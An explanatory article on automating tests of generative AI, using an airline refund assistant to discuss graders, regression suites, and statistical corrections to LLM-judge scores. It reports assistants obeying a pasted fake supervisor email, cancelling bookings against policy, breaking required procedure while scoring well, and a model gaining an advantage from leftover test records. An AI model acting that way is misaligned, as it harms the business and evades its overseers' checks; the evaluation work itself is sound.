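# Automating Routine Tests of Generative AI While Keeping People on Critical Review

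## What gets tested, and who or what does the grading

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images (the output) in response to a request (the prompt). Organisations that build or use it test it by giving it many prompts and grading the outputs. A prompt suite is a fixed set of test prompts, each with a rule or standard for judging the output. In a regression test, testers rerun the suite after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken.

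Programmers have long tested ordinary software this way, usually with one right answer for each input. Tests of large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, usually can't rely on a single right answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives four reasons. The same prompt can produce different wording on two runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. Two sentences with few words in common can mean the same thing. There may be no written description of a good answer. And the company that supplies the model may update it without saying so, which can change how a previously working assistant behaves.

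Changes also cause problems in places nobody was checking. When Commey appended some general-purpose rules to the prompts of a small open model, its score on a test of answering from supplied documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The same kind of addition can help on one task and hurt on another, so a team has to rerun its test suite after every change. This creates a lot of grading, most of it dull, which explains much of the interest in automating it.

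### A refund request, from prompt to release

Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about refunds and to pay them when the policy allows. The cheapest tickets are refundable only within 24 hours of purchase, though a supervisor may make an exception after a death in the family.

Chatbots' mistakes about company policy can cost businesses money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but the airline's web page ruled out applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada gave no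 details of how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been generative AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots made up.

The imaginary airline writes a prompt to test its assistant before customers use it. In the prompt, a customer whose father has died wants a refund on the cheapest fare, bought three weeks ago. Under the accompanying standard, the assistant should look up the booking, pay nothing itself, explain the rule and pass the case to a supervisor. The airline then runs the prompt, and a second language model can play the customer if the test needs a conversation.

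The run produces the assistant's final reply and a transcript, which records every step, including any use of tools such as the booking system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. An assistant can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The opposite error matters just as much for the refund assistant, which can write a sympathetic refusal and pay the money anyway.

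A grader, which can be code, a language model or a person, then assigns a score, or a pass or fail. Because the assistant's behaviour varies from run to run, a single pass is weak evidence that it is reliable. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time, whose chance of succeeding on three runs out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%. Finally, somebody looks at the scores and decides whether to release the assistant. That person needs to know what the failures were as well as how many there were, because three failures in a hundred may be tolerable if they are clumsy sentences but not if they are payments the airline did not owe.

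### Code, language models and people as graders

A code-based grader is a program that checks an output by fixed rules, such as an exact match, a format check or a unit test (a short program that tests whether a piece of code works). In the refund case, it could check that the airline's database shows no new refund. Commey, using rough figures from earlier studies, puts the cost of exact matching at about one cent per thousand outputs. Such a program checks only what its author thought to specify, so this one would pass an assistant that withheld the refund but insulted the customer.

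An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade an AI system's outputs against a rubric, the written criteria and scoring levels. It suits the parts of the reply that a fixed rule cannot capture, such as whether the assistant explained the 24-hour rule clearly. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a similar refund request, but one that should be granted. The LLM judge assesses whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution and kept to what its policy lookup had returned. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and was no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns.

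Commey puts the cost of LLM judges at $10 to $50 per thousand outputs, which now looks high for simple checks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave 5,003 questions, each about one criterion for one output, to three LLM judges from their developers' cheaper tiers. Answering all the questions cost about $1.80 with the cheapest judge and about $20 with the most expensive. A "decision model", a newer kind of classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing an explanation, answered the same questions for six cents.

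Human graders cost $1,000 or more per thousand outputs by Commey's estimate, and they take days. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, or about $42 for five minutes on one output. A human grader gives the airline knowledge that is in neither the transcript nor the rubric. A supervisor knows how the company has treated bereaved customers before, and can judge whether this customer had a good case for an exception and whether the assistant handled the request decently, though two supervisors might disagree. A supervisor might also notice that the test itself is wrong because the policy changed last month.

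### The jobs inside a test

Grading is only one piece of the work, and talk of "automated testing" tends to blur the rest.

| Job | In the refund test |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Deciding that bereavement requests deserve more prompts than lost-luggage forms |
| Writing the prompts | Drafting the customer's message and the standard for a correct response |
| Running them | Sending each prompt to the assistant several times and storing the transcripts |
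| Grading the outputs | Marking each run pass or fail |
| Checking the graders | Asking supervisors to grade a sample of the same runs and comparing the verdicts |
| Interpreting the results | Working out whether six failures have one cause or six |
| Deciding on release | Accepting the remaining risk, or refusing it |

Automating tests usually means having software run the prompts and grade the outputs. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of official AI bodies, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores individual test items without direct human judgement of whether they are correct. The definition doesn't specify who chooses the items, writes the standard or acts on the score. Software can help with those jobs too, but a team that has automated its testing has generally kept people in charge of them.

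The jobs also affect one another. The same guidance warns that deciding to automate grading can lead testers to focus on whatever a machine can easily score, and it asks them to treat that decision as an explicit step in the design. Commey's advice on turning vague requirements into checks illustrates the risk. For a support chatbot, "helpful" might become a reply within five seconds that offers a next step and avoids jargon, while "accurate" might become dates and figures that match the source, with a refusal to answer when the sources are insufficient. These checks are sensible, but a fast, jargon-free reply that offers a next step can still be useless to the person who asked, and Commey keeps human review for the dimensions that remain subjective.

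Teams normally check a grader against human reference labels, which are people's judgements on a sample of the outputs. One measure is the catch rate, the share of bad outputs that the grader marks as bad. A grader can agree with people on most outputs and still have a low catch rate. If supervisors judge 95 out of 100 refund conversations to be fine, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time but has a catch rate of zero.

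### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same thing the same grade each time. It is valid if it measures what matters, which for the airline is whether the assistant applied the refund policy properly. A grader can easily be reliable without being valid. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade these systems, gives the example of a grader biased towards long answers, whose preferences can be perfectly stable even where length has nothing to do with correctness.

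Im (2026) measured the gap in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using a setting very close to the refund case. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop and recorded every change the assistant made to the database. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the assistant to cancel. The assistant cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the LLM judge passes it.

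When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's answer key, which specifies the correct final state of the database, on only 56.2% of conversations. Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations and confirmed 11 in which the assistant had made a change the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document in its instructions. A much stronger model passed 6 without the document and none with it, but with the document it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had found fully correct.

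A crude piece of code did better on this one error. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change had occurred, and it caught all 11 cases. The comparison was not quite fair, because the code had part of the answer key that the judge lacked. Eleven cases is also a small sample, and the two labellers, Im and a colleague, were from the same organisation. The code was not a valid check of much else. It missed 25 conversations in which the assistant was right to make a change but made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time. For example, an airline using the code would catch a refund that should not have been issued, but not a $900 refund that should have been $90.

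Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which irrelevant changes cannot affect. They asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that didn't affect the right answer, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that did. Averaging repeated verdicts from such a judge does not help, because repetition makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes in an audit of automated essay grading.

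Code can fail in the same way. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines an airline test in which some customers ask for things they cannot have, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An assistant that returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks, more than one built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the test came out. The check proposed above for the refund assistant, that no new refund should appear in the database, has the same flaw, because an assistant that has crashed will always pass it unless the airline also requires evidence that the customer got an answer.

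Checks on the final state also miss how the assistant reached it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores in which the assistant had broken required procedure, for example by doing a sum in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. The opposite error also occurs. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Anthropic counts this as a shortcoming of the test, but an airline might well agree with the failing grade, and rerunning the test would not resolve that disagreement.

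Human graders don't automatically have either property. Im's two labellers used the same policy document to judge whether the assistant had complied with it, and at first they agreed on only 65% of conversations. After a meeting to settle the criterion, they agreed on 74%.

### Automating the routine

Because graders differ so much in price and none is valid for everything, it makes sense to divide the work between machines and people, and official bodies recommend some version of this. Machines run the prompt suites and do the routine grading. People keep critical review, the careful examination of outputs, tests or results when the standard is contested, the work needs expertise or an error would have serious consequences. For the airline, code would check every run for forbidden payments, an LLM judge would grade the explanations, and supervisors would review the bereavement cases.

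Whether this works depends partly on what share of the important errors the automated graders catch, both in new outputs and in those their designers tuned them on. It also depends on how good the human reviewers are. A supervisor reading the two-hundredth transcript of the day, with a machine's "pass" already on the screen, may not add much. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, the airline could end up paying for a human review that only repeats the machine's grade.

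Routing means deciding which outputs an automated grader settles and which go to people. It is hard because the obvious method relies on the automated grader's own verdicts. In Im's experiment, 1,007 conversations failed against the answer key, but the LLM judge passed 929 of them. If a team had sent people only the conversations the judge failed, reviewers would have seen only 78 of these 1,007 failures, and the polite but forbidden cancellation would not have been among them.

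## How routine prompt tests run without a person

Once the airline has written its refund prompts and a standard for each, software can do much of the remaining testing, including comparing the scores with those of the last release and holding back a version that scores worse. This works best for regression tests, which check for faults that somebody has already seen. People still have to find those faults first and decide what to do when a test fails.

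### From one bad refund to a blocked release

Suppose a month after launch, the assistant refunds a non-refundable ticket because the customer pasted in an email that seemed to come from a supervisor. An engineer corrects the assistant's instructions and turns the incident into a test case. The case consists of the customer's messages, a test copy of the booking and a rule that no payment may go out.

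Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases of this kind, taken from bug reports, support requests and whatever the developers already check by hand. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a case, and the team should keep a reference solution (an output that passes every grader) to prove that the case can be passed. The suite also needs cases in which the customer is owed a refund, or an assistant that refuses everybody will get full marks. For the same reason, when Anthropic tested web search in its own chatbot, it had to include both questions that called for a search and questions that the model should answer from memory.

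The team then freezes the suite, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the assistant. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a compact frozen suite that covers core tasks and previously observed failures, for fields such as healthcare and clinical research. The team also has to freeze the starting data. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading records left over from earlier attempts. The airline should reset its test bookings before every run, because a refund left over from Monday's run could change Tuesday's result.

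A frozen test suite still needs an owner. If the airline extends its refund window from 24 to 48 hours, some of the stored standards become wrong. The owner has to correct them and rerun the current assistant to get a new baseline, the results that the software compares later versions with.

Each test case gets one or more graders. Anthropic advises grading with code where possible and with an LLM judge where necessary. The team also sets triggers, the events that start a run automatically. Zhou's triggers are a new model or provider, a change to the prompt templates or to retrieval (the search step that picks which documents the model sees), and a major update to the documents. A new fares page would therefore start the airline's tests even if the code had not changed. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media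 Development Authority (IMDA), adds scheduled reviews, which can use a subset of the tests.

Zhou would also let minor changes to a prompt trigger only part of the suite. That saves money, but it is hard to know in advance which changes are minor. Most people, for example, would have considered the general-purpose rules that did so much damage in Commey's experiment minor.

When a trigger fires, the software runs each case several times, grades the outputs and compares the grades with the baseline. Under Zhou's scheme, the new wording can differ from the old, but the software checks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal. It either blocks the release or flags the failing transcripts for a person to read. The airline might block a release over any forbidden payment and flag a drop in the clarity of explanations. Zhou rates the rerunning and alerting as highly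 suitable for automation but leaves experts to decide whether to accept the new version. The scheme is still a proposal with no set thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that it needs testing across several organisations.

Developers should keep regression suites separate from tests of new capability. Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass nearly 100% of the time, because it covers things the system can already do. A capability test starts with a low pass rate and gives developers something to work towards. Once the system passes it reliably, its cases can move into the regression suite. Adding the two scores together can hide regressions. If 100 regression cases fall from 99 passes to 94 while 100 capability cases rise from 30 to 40, the combined score rises by five even though five more regression cases fail.

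### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

An LLM may fail a test because its output varied between runs or because the supplier updated the model, whereas a tax calculator that fails a test has a bug in its code.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) measured how such updates affect accuracy in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. The models they used are long obsolete, but the study shows why regression tests for LLMs need different rules. They asked five models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023 to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used 1,000 comments from a general dataset and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried four versions of the prompt. They treated every pair of models as a possible update, which gave them 80 before-and-after comparisons. Accuracy fell in 59% of them, usually by more than five percentage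 points.

In one silent update, developers who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" were switched from a March 2023 version to a June version. Accuracy on the general comments fell from 77% to 67% with the plainest prompt but rose from 73% to 77% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A developer who had compared the two in the spring and chosen the plainest prompt for its higher accuracy would have been using the less accurate one by the summer.

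Some answers also became wrong when overall accuracy improved. About 11% of answers went from right to wrong in an update, and 88% of the updates that raised accuracy broke at least one previously correct answer. Many of these were not borderline cases. In 64% of them, the model's answer never varied when the researchers ran the same comment 20 times with the randomness turned up.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a team cannot treat every flipped answer as a bug, but that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. They suggest testing "slices", or groups of similar cases, and failing the test when a group's score drops by more than a set amount. Their data support this approach well. About 90% of the regressions on GitHub discussions were on toxic ones, which made up only 43% of that dataset. Among the 1,000 general comments, only 41 were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would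 have missed all 41 and still been 95.9% accurate, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt in the study.

Slices don't suit every test, though. The airline would not want to average a forbidden refund with 19 correct refusals. It makes more sense to require the assistant to pass every case where a single failure is unacceptable, and to use slices for qualities such as clarity, where some variation is normal.

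Silent updates give the team no event to trigger the tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap way to detect them. A model writes a large batch of made-up reviews and news stories, and a statistical test checks whether features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary differ from those of an earlier batch. The method could tell different models apart, including five from OpenAI, but those five varied widely in ability, and a small update may be harder to detect. The method also can't show whether the model has got worse at handling refunds, so it is best used to trigger the regression suite.

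A team that finds a regression still has to fix it. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, a paper from IBM Japan, describe how a team that switches models reuses its old test cases and then revises its prompts for the new model. They expect the revision to take about as much prompt-writing as the original application did.

*RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows the outputs of two models side by side. One LLM describes how the outputs differ, and another marks those that contain a particular error. Twelve people experienced in writing prompts had 15 minutes to find planted errors with a spreadsheet and 15 minutes with the tool. They found 86 errors with the spreadsheet and 165 with the tool. In a second task, adapting a prompt to a new model, those with the tool tried more revisions and ended with higher scores.

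The marking worked much less well. In a separate test on artificial data, 69% of the marked outputs contained the error, but the tool marked only 38% of the outputs that contained it. Dixit and colleagues count the accuracy of the marks as a benefit because it reduces how much people have to read. This seems the wrong priority for a regression test, since a reviewer who read only the marked outputs would miss most of the errors. The experiment better supports showing people the differences clearly than letting software choose what they see.

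It is unclear how many software projects test their prompts. *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) analyses 99 reports by students who built 21 LLM applications over a semester. The students had to write about their testing for their final evaluation, so their reports are a poor guide to how often working teams test.

### False alarms and repeated runs

Suppose a suite has 100 cases and the assistant passes each one 99% of the time. The chance that it passes all 100 in one run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the airline blocked a release whenever any case failed, it would block about 63% of releases in which nothing had changed. Ten runs a day would produce about six false alarms, and the engineers would soon stop looking at them.

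The airline could raise the alarm only when four or more cases failed. An unchanged assistant would then set it off in just under 2% of runs. But an update that completely broke three cases would go undetected in about 38% of runs, those in which the other 97 cases all passed.

Rerunning the failures works better here. If a case has to fail twice in a row to raise an alarm, the chance of a false alarm on that case is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and across the whole suite it is about 1%. A completely broken case will still fail both times, but one whose pass rate has slipped from 99% to 50% will do so only a quarter of the time, so the airline would need more runs to catch smaller declines like this reliably.

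All of these alarms are false as evidence that the update made the assistant worse, but if the grader is right, the assistant still produced a bad output. An assistant that wrongly pays out 1% of the time needs fixing even if the previous version was just as bad. For outputs that could cause severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", thresholds that allow no failures or almost none.

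The number of runs per case should depend on how the assistant will be used. If the runs are independent and each passes with probability *p*, all *k* runs pass with probability *p*ᵏ, as in Anthropic's 75% example. The chance of passing ten runs in a row is 90% when the pass rate per run is 99%, but falls to 35% when the rate is 90%. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that all *k* runs pass for systems that customers rely on. For a tool where one good attempt is enough, such as one that drafts several versions of a program, it suggests measuring the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

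Programmers can easily use the more forgiving measure by accident, because they sometimes rerun an unreliable test until it passes. An assistant that gets a refund wrong half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so this habit would let most such faults through.

A short series of passes can be misleading. A case that fails one run in four will pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. Ten passes are therefore good evidence that a case has not broken completely, but little evidence of whether it fails occasionally.

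### Comparing two versions case by case

Now suppose the airline has 200 prompts and is deciding whether to switch to a new model. The old model passes 180 and the new one passes 172. The new model fails 14 prompts that the old one passed and passes six that the old one failed, which can't be seen from the totals. The other 180 results are unchanged.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 20 cases that changed. If the new model were neither better nor worse, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 20 changes would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The 14-to-6 result is therefore inconclusive by the usual 5% standard. A split of 15 to 5 would have met that standard, with a probability of about 4%. Comparing the totals as if they came from two unrelated sets of prompts is less sensitive and would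 give a probability of about 22%.

An inconclusive total does not mean that the new model is safe. Someone can still read the 14 broken cases in about an hour. If three of them are payments to people who pasted in fake emails, the airline knows the new model is unsafe, regardless of the test result. The 14 might also share one cause, such as a date format that the new model misreads. Then they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 14, and the calculation doesn't apply because it assumes independent cases.

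The engineers should rerun the 14 cases before concluding much from them, because random variation can flip many results between pass and fail. If each of the 200 cases passed 90% of the time, two runs of the same unchanged assistant would show, on average, 18 newly failing cases and 18 newly passing ones. If instead 180 cases always passed and 20 always failed, the average score would be the same, but no results would flip.

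*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of this difference from real tests. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem and more between different problems. A failure on a table problem is therefore more likely to recur than one on a logic question, and a team that stores only the average cannot tell which kind of test it has.

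### Failures too rare for a suite to find

Some failures are so rare that a few hundred tests will almost certainly miss them. IMDA's Starter Kit states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. This figure is wrong if detection means seeing at least one failure. It comes from a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes a Singaporean programme that matched 17 organisations with outside testers. The article, by a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, does not show how the figure was calculated.

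If an assistant fails once in 10,000 runs on average, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure, the chance that every run passes has to fall to 0.0001, which gives *n* = ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 92,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs produces one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for a 99.99% chance |
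|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 920 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 92,000 |

Roughly 10,000 runs would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1%, so the article may have a misplaced decimal point. A company that followed the guidance and saw no failures would be far too confident. Most testers in the Singaporean programme used only a few hundred cases. With 300 runs, the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure is 3%.

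The cost of grading no longer rules out larger tests. At the prices in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the cheapest LLM judge could answer one question about each of 92,000 outputs for about $33, although running the assistant would cost extra. Human graders would cost at least $92,000 at Commey's rate. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. The 92,000 outputs would contain about nine real failures, and a grader that wrongly failed 1% of good outputs would add about 920 false ones. A grader that caught only half of real failures would need twice as many runs to have the same chance of catching at least one as a grader that caught them all.

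The arithmetic also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what customers will ask, which a frozen suite is not. The airline could reach 92,000 runs by running its 200 prompts 460 times each. It would learn a great deal about those prompts, but it might never discover that the assistant pays twice when two passengers on a booking have the same name. NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population. A suite built from past failures is an especially poor sample of that population, because the team chose its cases for having gone wrong.

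Repeating the same tests more often also can't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. Zhou relies on red teaming to find new attacks, with people or software deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and expects this work to remain partly manual. Successful attacks then become regression cases. Software can also generate thousands of varied customers and requests, which test more situations than a fixed set of cases, but a person has to decide what kinds of customer to simulate and whether an unfamiliar result is a failure.

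### Which checks can run unattended

One of Zhou's privacy tests is nearly ideal for full automation. The tester plants fictitious names and record numbers in the documents that an assistant can search, then asks questions designed to draw them out. A few lines of code can check the reply for those exact names and numbers. The criterion is objective and stable, the tester knows exactly which failure to look for, and the test is worth repeating after every update.

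Writing an automated check is worth the work when the test will be repeated. Reading 100 outputs from each of five runs, at five minutes an output, would take a person about 42 hours for every change to the assistant. If the airline will run a test only once, reading the outputs may be quicker than writing a grader and making sure it works.

Other checks lack one or more of these properties. There is no objective criterion for whether a reply to a bereaved customer is decent, though an LLM judge can flag the worst replies. A check on fares that change every week has an objective criterion but no stable standard, unless the airline connects it to the current price list. Zhou's bias tests compare replies to prompts that differ only in a detail such as the customer's age. Software can easily detect that one reply is shorter or less complete than the other, but an expert has to decide whether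 the difference is unfair.

Passing even a check with all four properties does not justify releasing a new version automatically. A pass shows only that the failures in the suite did not recur in those runs, and a mistaken release can pay out money before anybody notices. Software can still block an update when a payment test fails, because a mistaken block only delays the airline's update, and somebody can lift it after reading the transcript.

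## Statistical theory: correcting automated scores with a human sample

An assistant can get worse while its score stays the same, because the score depends on the LLM judge's mistakes as well as the assistant's. If people grade a random sample of the same outputs, a team can estimate the effect of the judge's mistakes and adjust the score. Statisticians worked out the basic arithmetic decades ago for surveys and medical tests, and researchers have recently adapted it to LLM judges. The adjustments work, but a team needs fresh human labels for each new version, and using the judge usually cuts the number needed by less than half.

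### How a judge's mistakes change the pass rate

A judge can fail a good output or pass a bad one. The pass rate it reports therefore combines the good outputs it rightly passes with the bad ones it misses:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × share of good outputs passed + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the airline's judge passes 95% of good replies and catches 60% of bad ones. If 90% of the replies are good, the judge's pass rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%. It is wrong about 8.5% of the replies, but its two kinds of mistake almost cancel out, so a team that only compared the judge's average with the supervisors' average would think the judge was excellent.

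Then an update lowers the true pass rate to 80%. The judge now passes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84% of outputs, so a ten-point fall looks like a fall of 5.5 points. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, it shrinks every difference between versions by the same factor, which is the share of good outputs passed plus the catch rate minus 1, or 0.55 here. Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, which would give every version the same score.

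The judge's error rates may change between versions. Perhaps the old version's bad replies were garbled, while the new version's are polite and clear but get the policy wrong. If the catch rate drops to 30%, the judge's score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%. The score has risen by half a point even though the true pass rate has fallen by ten points.

Grading more outputs does not help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overrates systems below a certain true pass rate and underrates those above it. That rate is about 89% for the airline's original judge. They also simulated a judge that passed 90% of good outputs and caught 70% of bad ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around its raw score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few pass rates where the judge's mistakes cancelled out.

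### Working back to the true pass rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the same equation for the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + catch rate − 1) ÷ (share of good outputs passed + catch rate − 1)

For the first update, this gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 ÷ 0.55 = 80%, which is correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Testers of AI systems rarely use anything like it. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining verdicts from several wordings of the judge's prompt.

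The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the error rates are right for the outputs being graded. With the error rates above, the airline's judge should pass between 40% of replies (if all are bad) and 95% (if all are good). If it passed 97%, the corrected pass rate would be an impossible 104%, so either the error rates are wrong for this version or chance has pushed the score out of range. But most wrong error rates give a believable corrected rate, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

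A team normally has to estimate the error rates from human labels, and dividing by Youden's index magnifies any error in those estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty came from the test's false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

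Testers of a good AI system have the same difficulty with the catch rate. If 90% of the airline's replies are good, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 bad ones, and a catch rate estimated from 20 replies has a standard error of about 11 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample to decide how many good and bad outputs to label. The airline could find more bad replies in old bug reports, but the judge may catch those more easily than the ones it now grades.

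A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 that people passed. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than this. Even with unlimited judge scores, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise on even one system. Their formula puts the required accuracy at about 93% if the system's true pass rate is 90%, and about 99% if the pass rate is 99%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, met the condition, but one did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

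### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average grade over all the outputs and adds a correction, which is the average of the human's grade minus the judge's grade on a labelled sample.

For example, the judge grades 10,000 replies and passes 90%. Supervisors label a random 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 8% of the 200 and wrongly failed 2%. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 90 − 8 + 2 = 84%.

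The supervisors' labels can give an estimate on their own, but including the judge makes it more precise. Suppose that by luck the 200 replies were easier than usual, so that the supervisors passed 87% of them. The judge, making the same mistakes, would have passed 93% of those 200 but only 90% of the full 10,000. That 3-point difference indicates that the sample was easier than the full set, so the method lowers the estimate from 87% to 84%.

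The benefit depends on how much the differences between the human and judge grades vary. In the example, the difference is −1 for 8% of the labelled replies, +1 for 2% and zero for the other 90%, which gives a variance of 0.0964. The variance of the judge's grades is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.0964 ÷ 200 + 0.09 ÷ 10,000), or about 2.2 points. The human labels alone would give √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200), or about 2.6 points. To reach 2.2 points without the judge, the supervisors would have to label about 274 replies instead of 200.

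This modest gain can still be worth having. At the $42 per output that *Metric Match* cites for an oncologist, 74 more labels would cost about $3,100. Even the most expensive judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment could check 10,000 outputs against one criterion for about $40.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does much worse with the same data. If the judge also passes 90% of the labelled replies, it catches 50% of bad replies and passes 97.6% of good ones. The corrected pass rate is again 84%, but its standard error is about 3.7 points, so the supervisors' labels alone would give a more precise estimate. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the 84% pass rate the supervisors found in a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more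 precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

A very bad judge can still make the basic form of prediction-powered inference less precise than human labels alone, because its mistakes add noise. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that the team chooses to minimize the standard error. The weight is zero for a useless judge and about 0.7 in the airline example, where the 200 human labels then give as much precision as about 299 would alone.

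Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but people have to label a random sample of the outputs whose pass rate the team wants to know. If supervisors labelled only replies that customers had complained about, the estimate would be far too low. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises testers to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The team also can't correct the scores with labels it already used to improve the judge. If an engineer kept rewriting the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with those 200 labels, the judge would probably be less accurate on the other 9,800 replies than on the 200.

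The team can get the same benefit even more simply by sorting the 10,000 replies by the judge's verdict before sampling. Supervisors then label 180 of the 9,000 passes and 20 of the 1,000 failures, chosen at random within each group. Because both groups are sampled at the same 2% rate, the estimate is the share of the 200 replies that the supervisors pass. Its standard error is about 2.1 points, the same as with PPI++, and the team doesn't have to calculate a correction.

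Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using sets of outputs that people had already labelled and revealing only some of the labels to each method. In their main comparisons, they sorted the outputs into ten bands by automatic score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Taking more labels from some bands than others sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates less accurate when the judge was confident about outputs on which the human verdicts varied. The simpler, proportional design seems the sensible place for most teams to start.

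All these methods correct the average but not the individual grades. In the example, about 800 of the 9,000 replies that the judge passed are bad, and the correction doesn't show which ones.

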